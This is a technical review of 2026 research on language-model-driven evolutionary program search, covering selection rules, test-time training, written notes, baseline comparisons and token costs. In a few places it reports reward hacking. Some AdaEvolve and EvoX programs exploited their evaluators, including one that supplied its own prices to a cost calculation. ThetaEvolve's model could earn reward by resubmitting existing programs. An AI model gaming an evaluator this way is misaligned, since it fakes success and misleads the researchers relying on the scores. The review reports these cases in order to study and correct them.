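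Lange and colleagues also tested the components on this task. A hill climber improved quickly and then stalled, while the search with weighted parent selection kept improving. Always returning to the starting program did worst. Rejecting near-duplicates helped substantially, though the language-model judge added little to the similarity check. Lange and colleagues describe the benefit of adaptive model choice as significant in the text but slight in a figure caption.

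### AdaEvolve

AdaEvolve, from a group at Berkeley, adjusts its search strategy according to recent progress. For each island it calculates δ, the relative gain of a new candidate over the island's best program, or zero if there is no gain. It then updates a running average G of δ², and sets the probability of exploring to

0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G)

When the search explores, it picks a parent at random and prompts the language model for a different approach. Otherwise it is more likely to pick high-scoring parents, and it prompts for refinements. The probability of exploring is 70 percent when there has been no recent progress and G is near zero, and it falls towards 10 percent as gains grow.

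The formula has little effect unless gains are very large. The probability would settle at about 65 percent if every candidate improved on the last by 10 percent, and at 69 percent if the gains were 1 percent. It would reach 40 percent only if the score kept doubling.

AdaEvolve also uses a bandit rule to split the budget among islands. If one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, the second has the larger relative gain, but its program is still far behind. AdaEvolve therefore divides both gains by the best score on any island, which makes the first gain count 20 times as much.

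When every island stalls, a separate language model reads the problem, the evaluator and recent failures, and suggests a new approach for later prompts. The team removed each of these components in turn and ran each version three times.

| Version | Circle packing, average | Signal processing, average |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdaEvolve | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Exploration fixed at 30 percent | 2.591 | 0.681 |
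| Islands take turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| No suggested approaches | 2.521 | 0.548 |

The exploration test changes the amount of exploration as well as its timing, because the formula usually sets exploration far above 30 percent. The test is therefore only weak evidence that adapting during the run helps.

Removing the separate model's suggestions reduced performance the most. One circle-packing run stalled at 2.5414 until iteration 15, when the separate model suggested a standard optimiser for problems with constraints. The next candidate used it and scored 2.6095. Much of AdaEvolve's advantage may therefore come from new ideas in the prompt, and less from the choice of parent.

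### EvoX

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, go further and have a language model rewrite the selection rule itself. An EvoX strategy is a piece of code that picks the parent, picks other programs to show, and decides whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or any change at all. The search works as follows:

1. It uses one strategy for a fixed number of iterations, normally a tenth of the budget.
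2. It measures how much the best score rose.
3. If the gain is too small, a language model receives earlier strategies, their results and a statistical summary of the archive, and writes a modified strategy.
4. If the new code passes a check, the search switches to it and keeps the whole archive.

The paper describes a run on the signal-processing task, in which a program must remove noise without smoothing away real changes or reacting too late. The run began with parents chosen at random.

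| Iteration | New strategy | Later jump in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Refine the best program | None |
| 40 | Combine programs that do well on different measures | 0.119 |
| 60 | Favour neglected parents and ask for redesigns | 0.056 |
| 90 | Make small refinements | 0.022 |

The largest jump came after the search began pairing filters with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow one with a more responsive one. This fits Novikov and colleagues' suggestion that using several scores helps a search. EvoX's final score was 34 percent higher than that of a search that chose parents at random throughout. A single run isn't enough to show that each switch caused the jump that followed it.

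EvoX's best run with Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.743, above the 0.727 that Farahbakhsh and colleagues calculated for the exact noise-free signal. If both scores used the same formula, the gain above 0.727 did not come from better filtering.

The EvoX and AdaEvolve papers give these average scores for circle packing, over three runs of 100 iterations each.

| System | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
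| OpenEvolve | 2.531 | 2.541 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.464 | 2.622 |
| AdaEvolve | 2.629 | 2.632 |
| EvoX | 2.632 | 2.633 |

All three OpenEvolve runs with Gemini stopped at 2.541, the score at which AdaEvolve stalled before the suggestion. ShinkaEvolve did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, but the tests used one language model at a time, so it could not choose adaptively among models.

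Liu, Agarwal and colleagues also compared costs on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. To pass a score of 0.031 with GPT-5, EvoX needed less than a dollar of model calls, ShinkaEvolve $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. These rankings may not hold for other models and problems, since *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found no fixed strategy that was reliably best under equal budgets.

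### ThetaEvolve trains the model

In all these systems, the language model stays the same and only its prompts improve. ThetaEvolve also updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, during the search. This is called test-time training because the model trains on the problem it has to solve.

At each step, ThetaEvolve picks 32 parent programs and asks the language model for 16 edits to each. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce edits like those that scored above the average of their group of 16. The model could collect rewards by resubmitting a program that already scores well, so the system penalises any candidate that matches a program in the archive.

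The main experiments ran each setting three times, using a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. On circle packing, the average after 65 steps was 2.635984 with training and 2.635420 without. Training also gave better averages on the other three problems, even when the untrained search continued for 100 steps. The gap was much wider for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It averaged 2.350 after 200 steps with training, but reached only 2.099 after 600 steps without it.

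To test whether the weights had stored anything useful, the team froze the small model partway through its circle-packing training and used it in a new search. The search improved faster than it did with the original model. The frozen model also did better on average on problems it had not trained on, where a set of circle-packing programs could not have helped directly. But when every attempt began from the starting program, the trained model did worse than an untrained one that could build on archived programs.

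### TTT-Discover's training objective

ThetaEvolve uses a standard form of reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average reward. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that this is the wrong aim for discovery, where only the best result counts. Their system, TTT-Discover, instead maximises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over the model's attempts from a given parent, and β controls how much the best attempts dominate. When β is close to zero, this behaves like maximising the average. As β grows, the highest reward matters more and more.

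Training makes an attempt with reward R more likely if its exp(βR) is above the average over the attempts, and less likely if it is below. The adjustment is the attempt's exp(βR) divided by that average, minus 1. For example, suppose four attempts from the same parent have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.62.

| Reward | Adjustment when maximising the average | Adjustment in TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
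| 0 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.25 | +2.13 |

Ordinary training encourages the attempt that scored 1 because it beat the average, whereas TTT-Discover discourages that attempt and strongly encourages the best one. The actual system also penalizes moving too far from the original model and makes a small correction to the average.

When β was fixed, large values made early training unstable, and small values gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each parent, so that the weights on the attempts are as concentrated as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. That condition gives the value of 1.62 in the example.

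### How TTT-Discover chooses parents

The rule for choosing parents comes from PUCT, the tree-search formula in DeepMind's Go and chess programs. It gives every archived program s a priority:

priority(s) = Q(s) + c × D × P(s) × √(1 + T)/(1 + n(s))

- Q(s) is the best reward among the program's direct children, or its own reward if it has never been a parent.
- c sets the strength of exploration, and is 1 in the experiments.
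- D is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the archive.
- P(s) depends on rank. With three programs, it is 1/2 for the best, 1/3 for the next and 1/6 for the last.
- T is the number of times the search has used any program as a parent.
- n(s) is the number of times it has used s or any of its descendants.

Suppose the archive has room for only three programs. B is a child of A, and C is unrelated to both. The search has used A as a parent 14 times and B once, so T is 15 and √(1 + T) is 4. The rewards run from 8 to 10, so D is 2.

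| Program | Own reward | Best child | n | Q | Exploration term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 2 × 1/2 × 4/16 = 0.25 | 9.25 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 × 1/3 × 4/2 = 1.33 | 8.33 |
| C | 8 | None | 0 | 8 | 2 × 1/6 × 4/1 = 1.33 | 9.33 |

The search picks C, although it has the lowest reward. A hill climber would have picked A for the fifteenth time.

The formula comes close to measuring the value of a stepping stone, because once a parent has been used, its score depends on how well its children did. But Q covers only one generation, so a program with poor children and excellent grandchildren gets no credit for the grandchildren. The search also keeps only the two best children each time it uses a parent, and at most about 1,000 programs overall, so a low-scoring stepping stone can easily be dropped before the formula ranks it highly.

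### Results and cost

Each TTT-Discover run has 50 steps. At each step the search picks eight parents, and the model makes 64 attempts from each, so a full run has 25,600 attempts. The main model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate the cost at about $500 per run.

| Problem | Best human result | AlphaEvolve | 25,600 independent samples | TTT-Discover |
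|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Convolution with a low peak (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Convolution close to a block (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix routine on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |

Independent sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's record on the Erdős problem, so that record is poor evidence that a search must accumulate discoveries. On the matrix routine, independent sampling fell far short of the best human program. TTT-Discover also improved ShinkaEvolve's second-place score in a past programming contest to one that would have won. In cell biology, it beat the standard method for removing noise from gene measurements, though an outside reviewer warned that better scores on this task may not lead to new biological insights.

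With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover beat ThetaEvolve on both convolution problems with fewer attempts, though only by 0.9472 to 0.9468 on the block problem.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed components on the matrix routine and reported the fastest program from each version.

| Training | Starts from archived programs | Fastest program, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |
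| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Adding the archive to independent sampling cut the time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds, while adding training without the archive cut it only to 5,274. Training made a large difference once the model could start from archived programs, which fits ThetaEvolve's result. The waiting-time calculation explains both results. A model that starts from scratch almost never produces a very good program, so it has few good examples to learn from.

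### Stored in weights or in notes

Both papers leave open what training the weights adds. The trained weights might hold skills that are hard to put into a prompt, or just lessons that a page of notes could hold as well. In October 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* They kept the archives and parent-selection rules of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve but replaced the training with written notes.

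The system keeps two kinds of notes, which the same language model updates every two steps. One is a list of up to 24 practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common programming error. The other describes ideas that improved a program, where they worked and how to apply them. For half of the new candidates, the model picks one of these ideas and writes instructions for applying it to the parent program.

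| Problem | System and model | No training or notes | Training | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with a low peak (lower is better) | TTT-Discover, 120B | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Convolution close to a block (higher) | TTT-Discover, 120B | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | TTT-Discover, 120B | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| Convolution close to a block (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8B | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
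| Low peak, negative values allowed (lower) | ThetaEvolve, 8B | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| Largest determinant of a matrix of +1s and −1s (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8B | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Notes also gave better results in all three comparisons that used an 8-billion-parameter model in TTT-Discover. In these comparisons, they cut computation by 83 to 85 percent, even counting the calls that maintain the notes, and running time by 48 to 58 percent, excluding evaluation. On the low-peak problem, the running time fell from 11.8 hours to 5.4.

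The savings are more convincing than the scores, because Liu, Chen and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers rather than rerunning training. They also ran their own versions only once on the ThetaEvolve problems. Their untrained search scored 0.9474 on the block problem, while the best of three untrained runs in the original paper scored 0.9433 after the same number of steps. That difference is more than three times the gap between the scores for notes and training. The lead on the low-peak problem with negative values is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

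Combining notes with training did worse than notes alone on both problems where the team tried it. This suggests that the two methods store largely the same information, although training may also have made the model worse at writing and using notes.

Every version in this comparison kept an archive of programs, so the result isn't evidence that weights or notes work better than stored programs. It suggests that, with an archive in place, written lessons can provide most of the benefit of training with a fraction of the resources. Training may still be better at carrying over what was learned from one problem to another. ThetaEvolve's trained model did better on problems it had never seen, while Liu, Chen and colleagues started every run with empty notes and did not test whether lessons from one problem help with another.

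## Controlled tests of what the search strategy adds, 2026

Papers that introduce a new search strategy usually report that it beats older ones, often from three runs or fewer. In 2026, several teams tested the strategies more carefully, giving each the same models, problems and budget and comparing them with much simpler methods.

### Three claims in one

The usual case for these systems combines three claims, and each needs a different comparison.

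| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Building on earlier results helps | Any search that reuses results against independent sampling |
| Keeping diverse results helps | A varied archive against a search that changes only its best candidate |
| Elaborate selection rules help | A full system against a simple rule for choosing parents |

Independent sampling doesn't build on earlier results, so when it does as well as a full system, that is evidence against the benefit of building on them. Sequential best-of-N asks for N changes to the best candidate so far, keeps the best result and repeats. Its successes are evidence against the benefit of elaborate rules and varied archives, but building on earlier results may still explain all of the improvement. Of the three claims, AlphaEvolve's own ablations support only the one about building on earlier results.

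### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts, with a budget of $20 per problem for model calls. One team member works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped run it, so the team is unlikely to have handled the system carelessly.

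The two baselines were independent sampling and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs at a time. After the first batch, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. These are picked at random from the programs that ran successfully, without favouring those that scored higher. After ten batches, the process starts again from scratch.

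| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with a low peak (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Convolution close to a block (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
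| Ratio of distances among 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached the same value on two of the nine problems, so those results are weak evidence of the methods' relative strength. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three.

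A method that picks programs at random did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, which suggests that elaborate selection rules add little. Building on earlier programs has more support, since sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two, even though its longer prompts meant it produced fewer programs for the same money.

These counts could easily have been different, because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. When they ran it three more times on circle packing with a similarly plain prompt, only one run reached 2.63598.

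The team also tried two other kinds of task, with contrasting results. In ten machine-learning competitions, each limited to 24 hours, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two, while sequential sampling did so in six. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests. However, each method generated only 50 programs per contest problem, which leaves little room for a long chain of improvements.

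### Hints and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve reached its record in three of three runs with the expert hints in its default circle-packing prompt, and in one of three without them. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it fits Georgiev and colleagues' experience that AlphaEvolve did much better when a specialist wrote the prompt.

The same hints lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make, which other methods may not make. If two teams use their own prompts, a comparison of their systems may mostly measure the prompts.

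Changing the mathematical formulation had an even larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The problem is to minimize the product of the distances from zero at which each one last takes a negative value. The standard formulation builds the function from four polynomials and leaves only three numbers to choose. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines each lowered the best published value from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

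Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials, which reduced numerical errors, and allowed eight of them instead of four. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482 on the same 20-dollar budget. The new formulation, which again came from people rather than the search, lowered the value by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as the search had under the old one.

Restricting a problem has the opposite effect. When the team capped the radius of every circle at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. They conclude that a problem's formulation limits how good the result can be, and that simple and complex methods reach that limit about equally well.

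That conclusion is convincing for small problems. With only three numbers to choose, almost any competent optimiser finds the best values, so the search strategy can hardly matter. The conclusion is less convincing for the convolution that should look like a block, where the function may have any number of steps. With the function limited to ten steps, the methods scored 0.867 or 0.868. Without the limit, they scored between 0.874 and 0.896 for 20 dollars, which is well below the best possible score, since Georgiev and colleagues' longer search reached 0.961.

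### Choosing winners on noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the search methods on agent scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. The questions came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 each year. Each method searched for a scaffold that did well on the 2024 questions, with each question normally asked three times. The team then tested each method's best scaffold on the 2025 questions.

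Every automated search produced a scaffold whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on the new questions. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to the same question, did better than all of these scaffolds, and its accuracy fell by only about 5 percent.

Most of the excess drop probably comes from selecting a scaffold that scored well by chance. The team estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a measured accuracy to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is.

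When the team measured the winners again with ten repetitions, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. They then retested the top fifth of the scaffolds from independent sampling more thoroughly before choosing one. This better measurement helped more than a better search strategy had, and the chosen scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

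### Thirty strategies against a greedy baseline

Gupta and colleagues split OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover's search method, without its training, into components. They started from sequential best-of-N and added these one at a time, which gave 30 strategies. They tested the strategies with four open models, from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and the convolution close to a block. The 12 combinations of model and problem required more than 3.1 million model outputs.

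Within each combination, every strategy had the same number of outputs per run: 1,600 for the two small models, 320 for the 20-billion-parameter model and 160 for the largest. With a small model, sequential best-of-N ran for 100 rounds, each producing 16 modified versions of the best program so far.

To measure how much the baseline's results vary by chance, the team ran it 100 times for each combination with a small model and 30 times for each with a large one. They ran every other strategy five times and kept the best result. They then drew five baseline runs at random, recorded the best, and repeated the draw 100,000 times. They counted a strategy's best result as significant for a combination if fewer than 5 percent of the draws matched it.

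A strategy can pass this test in one combination and fail in another, so the team also looked at all 12 together. They measured how often a strategy's results beat freshly drawn baseline results in at least seven combinations. To see how often this could happen by chance, they mixed the strategy's scores with the baseline's, treated five picked at random as the strategy's, and repeated the calculation.

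The highest-ranked strategy, a small change to the baseline, picks the best program as the parent 80 percent of the time and a random earlier program the other 20 percent. In 91.4 percent of the draws, it beat the baseline in most combinations. A strategy no better than the baseline would do that well only 2.3 percent of the time (a p-value of 0.023). But the team tested 30 strategies, and even if none were better than the baseline, at least one would have about an even chance of doing this well. After the team corrected for the number of strategies, the p-value was 0.678, which is no evidence of an advantage.

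The complete OpenEvolve configuration ranked last. In only 3.3 percent of the draws did it beat the baseline in most combinations. Its results varied greatly across combinations. Scores on both problems below are fractions of a reference value. With a single island, it averaged 0.44 on circle packing with the 3-billion-parameter model, against 0.71 for the baseline, and 0.59 on the Heilbronn problem with the 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.32 for the baseline. With four islands, the Heilbronn average dropped to 0.12.

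The results rule out any one strategy having a large advantage across most models and problems, but they don't show that the strategies are equally good. Five runs can reveal a large advantage but easily miss a small one, and the correction for 30 strategies makes small ones even harder to detect. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. On the Heilbronn problem, sequential best-of-N averaged 0.11 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.83 with the 20-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model had only a fifth as many outputs.

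Gupta and colleagues did not include independent sampling in their comparison, but one of their strategies, which picks every parent at random from all earlier programs, comes close to testing accumulation. It averaged less than sequential best-of-N in at least 10 of the 12 combinations. With the 4-billion-parameter model on the Heilbronn problem, it averaged 0.11, compared with 0.32 for sequential best-of-N. Building on good results worked better than building on arbitrary ones, so selection by score matters, although refining the selection method often makes little difference.

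The team recommends choosing the strategy during the search. Scores halfway through a run predicted final scores well, so they used their recorded runs to simulate a contest between strategies. The contest starts with 12 strategies and keeps the best five after a quarter of a run, two after half and one after three quarters, using the same total budget as five complete runs. It reached an average score of 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 percent for five runs of sequential best-of-N and 82.49 percent for five runs of one strategy picked at random. The gain was modest, but no rule for choosing parents produced one reliably.

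### More runs or longer runs

A team with a fixed budget must also decide how many runs to start and how long to continue each one. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and GPT-5-mini as the language model. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score from any smaller number of runs, stopped after any number of iterations. They found that the ranking of the strategies depends on the budget. The Heilbronn problem is a clear example because its evaluator checks the output properly.

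| Strategy | Expected score, one run | Expected best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |

AdaEvolve leads with one run and EvoX with 40. A reversal like this can happen when one strategy has a higher average score and the other varies more between runs. Suppose strategy A averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 2, and strategy B averages 98 with a standard deviation of 5. A is the better choice for a single run. The best of 40 runs is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, which is roughly 104 for A and 109 for B.

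Most published rankings of these systems rest on one to three runs, so they mainly describe the average run. Records such as FunSearch's set of 512 points come from the best of many runs. A strategy can have a good average run but a mediocre best run, or the reverse.

The best way to split a budget also varied. On PRISM, a task about placing language models on chips to serve users efficiently, the best plan with a tenth of the full budget was four runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 iterations for OpenEvolve. The choice hardly affected the score, however. One full run of EvoX scored 26.254 on average, and the best of 40 scored 26.256. AdaEvolve improved more with extra runs, from 26.285 to 26.788.

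The full-budget results are more relevant to whether improvements keep accumulating over longer runs. On PRISM, EvoX stopped improving after 60 iterations, while on database transaction scheduling, OpenEvolve and EvoX kept improving until about iteration 160. Nobody yet knows how to predict when a run will stop improving.

### Counting tokens instead of candidates

All these comparisons count candidates or model calls, except for Gideoni and colleagues', which uses dollar budgets. But a prompt that contains a parent and several archived programs costs much more to process than one that only describes the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers charge for. Each candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in the three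 evolutionary strategies and 4,000 to 6,000 in independent sampling. When both generate the same number of candidates, evolution uses nearly six times as many tokens.

The team generated 8,000 independent programs for each task and compared the methods again at equal token cost. They also excluded programs that exploited the evaluators, such as AdaEvolve's one-transaction schedules. The table shows the evolutionary strategies' best scores divided by the best scores from independent sampling.

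| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Broadcasting data between clouds | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, evolution's advantage was 5 percent or less. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28 percent. Oved and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since editing a good program keeps improving it on the Heilbronn problem, while a fresh attempt is almost as good on the others.

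For the three computer-systems tasks, this is the strongest evidence against the claim that accumulation helps. In circle packing, however, a small percentage gap matters more because the last few percent are hard to gain. Successive records differ by less than 0.1 percent, so a score 4 percent below the record of 2.636 is an ordinary result. That score is about 2.53, roughly where OpenEvolve stalled in earlier tests.

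The comparison also stops at the number of tokens the independent samples used, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used. At that point, doubling the number of independent samples no longer improved the circle-packing score and raised the Heilbronn score by only 1.4 percent, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. On those two problems, the advantage of building on earlier results would probably grow with a larger budget.

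The audit weakens one result from *Evolution or Illusion*. On the cloud-broadcasting task, EvoX had ranked last with one run and first with 40. Its top program turned out to exploit the evaluator, which calculated transfer costs from prices the program itself supplied.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) tests accumulation more cleanly. It uses sequential best-of-N throughout and varies only how it divides a fixed number of calls. At one extreme, all 128 calls modify the starting program, while at the other, each call modifies the best program found by earlier calls. The prompts are similar, and the amount of computation differs by less than 15 percent.

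With an 8-billion-parameter model, searching over several rounds raised the circle-packing score by 0.119 and the score for spacing out 16 points by 0.102, where 1 equals the best published result. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they come from whichever division of the calls did best. On the point-spacing task with 512 calls, the gain was still 0.115 for a 14-billion-parameter model but only 0.016 for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores had levelled off.

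### Does the search need variety?

Gupta and colleagues tested a search that always changes the best candidate, and it held up well against 29 alternatives. *RankEvolve* (2026), a paper on evolving the formulas that search engines use to rank documents, gives the usual argument for a varied archive, which is that always changing the best candidate "would quickly stagnate the search". Some of the alternatives that Gupta and colleagues tested picked parents from the best 10, 20 or 30 programs instead. Across the 31 comparisons in their results, this led to one significant gain, about what chance alone would produce.

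But high-scoring programs may all be closely related, so a longer list of them adds little variety. Occasionally changing a random earlier program adds more variety. On the Heilbronn problem, doing this 20 percent of the time raised the average from 0.83 to 0.92 with the 20-billion-parameter model and from 0.77 to 0.83 with the largest. With each model, the best of five runs beat all 30 baseline runs. On circle packing, it made almost no difference with either model.

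Xing and colleagues also found that a single greedy search can get stuck on the Heilbronn problem. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 512 calls, it averaged 0.678, compared with 0.738 for ShinkaEvolve. Their own method, BaSE, averaged 0.874 by running ten searches side by side and giving more calls to the promising ones. Across eight combinations of model and task, BaSE scored 12.3 percent higher on average than the strongest island-based system. Part of this gain may come from having ten chances to start well. BaSE gets its variety from running separate searches, none of which needs a grid of cells or a measure of novelty.

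Direct tests of MAP-Elites are harder to find. *ParEVO* (2026), on evolving programs that run on many processors at once, credits MAP-Elites with finding fast programs where simpler methods produced none that worked. But only the full system used a language model specially trained for the task, so comparing it with the version without MAP-Elites can't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the paths that searches take. They ran the same simple evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes through 30 or 60 cities, finding equations that fit data, and packing bins. Each run lasted 30 generations of ten candidates, and two runs for every model and task produced 72,000 candidates in all.

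A model's ability to solve a task without any search partly predicted its final score, but how often the search set a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation between runs. The link between frequent improvement and final score is partly true by definition, since a run that never improves can't finish well. Good runs made many small improvements rather than a few large ones followed by long plateaus.

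Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the most similar earlier one, was almost unrelated to the final score. It helped only when the candidates in a generation were already close together. Novel candidates near good solutions often led to a new best score, but those from a search scattered over many regions usually did not. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B, for example, started out about equally good at the 60-city problem. Gemini's candidates gradually gathered in one region and kept improving, while Mistral's remained novel throughout but improved little.

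Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of a good model's proposals with those of a model that solved the task about as well on its own but was worse at improving existing solutions. As the share of replacements rose, scores fell steadily on the 60-city and bin-packing tasks, and less consistently on a prompt-writing task. This supports the idea that small improvements matter, but they acknowledge that changing the model also changes other things.

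These findings count against novelty for its own sake, much like novelty search's failure in the maze without outer walls. They are weaker evidence about whether unusual candidates can be stepping stones to better ones, because the search picked parents only from the top fifth of its candidates. An unusual candidate with a low score could not become a parent. Such candidates might have been more useful in a search that kept them.

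### Small models, small budgets and hard problems

These tests used weak models, so they may understate what the more elaborate systems add. Gupta and colleagues' largest model had 120 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o that were well behind the best by 2026. A small model may be unable to use the extra programs that OpenEvolve puts in the prompt, and a stronger one might benefit from them. But a stronger model could equally need less help, because its edits can skip some of the intermediate programs. Oved and colleagues repeated part of their study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and again found a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, but the advantages were a different size with a third model.

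The objection that the budgets were too small is stronger. Archives are meant to keep a search from stalling, but a short search may end before it would stall. In *ThetaEvolve*'s tests, a large archive overtook a small one only after about 20,000 proposals. Gupta and colleagues' runs ended after at most 1,600 outputs, so they could have missed a similar advantage.

Gideoni and colleagues reply that 20 dollars is at least as much as people normally spend on these benchmarks, and that their results probably hold for much larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. That result supports their view that elaborate selection rules add little. But evidence from longer searches mostly suggests that building on earlier solutions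 helps. On TTT-Discover's matrix routine, for example, independent sampling fell far behind searches that kept an archive.

The 11-dimensional kissing number is the hardest case for the baselines. Both reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve found 593. All three low-budget searches finished more than 150 spheres short of the best arrangement mathematicians already knew. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often try to write down an arrangement directly and, at least at first, don't extend known ones. The researchers had expected building on earlier answers to help with this problem, but sequential sampling did no better than independent sampling.

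The gap between 438 and 593 shows that simple methods with a 20-dollar budget do not match AlphaEvolve on every problem. AlphaEvolve's selection rules may not explain the gap, because it probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. ShinkaEvolve also has elaborate selection rules, but it found the fewest spheres of any method when given the same 20 dollars as the baselines.

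## Coding agents that direct their own search, 2026

In most of the systems described so far, a fixed algorithm selects what the language model sees. AdaEvolve and EvoX adjust their rules during a run, but only within limits their designers set. In 2026 several teams gave these decisions to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run code and use other tools over many steps. The agent decides which earlier candidates to reread, what to test next and when to abandon an idea.

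In their paper on AgentDiscover, Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue for letting the agent direct its own search. Their argument starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. A rule for choosing parents is built on human knowledge, because its designer has to guess before the run that it will suit the problem. No fixed rule has proved best across problems, and the best one may change during a run. A language model's training data includes descriptions of MAP-Elites and tree search, so the model can use either when it seems helpful. A stronger model would then improve the search as well as the candidates, whereas under a fixed rule it can improve only the candidates.

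The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model will choose well because no selection rule is best. If elaborate rules rarely beat a simple one, as Gupta and colleagues found, there may be little to gain from choosing better among them. But an agent can also run experiments before it proposes anything, which could help even if its choice of parents does not.

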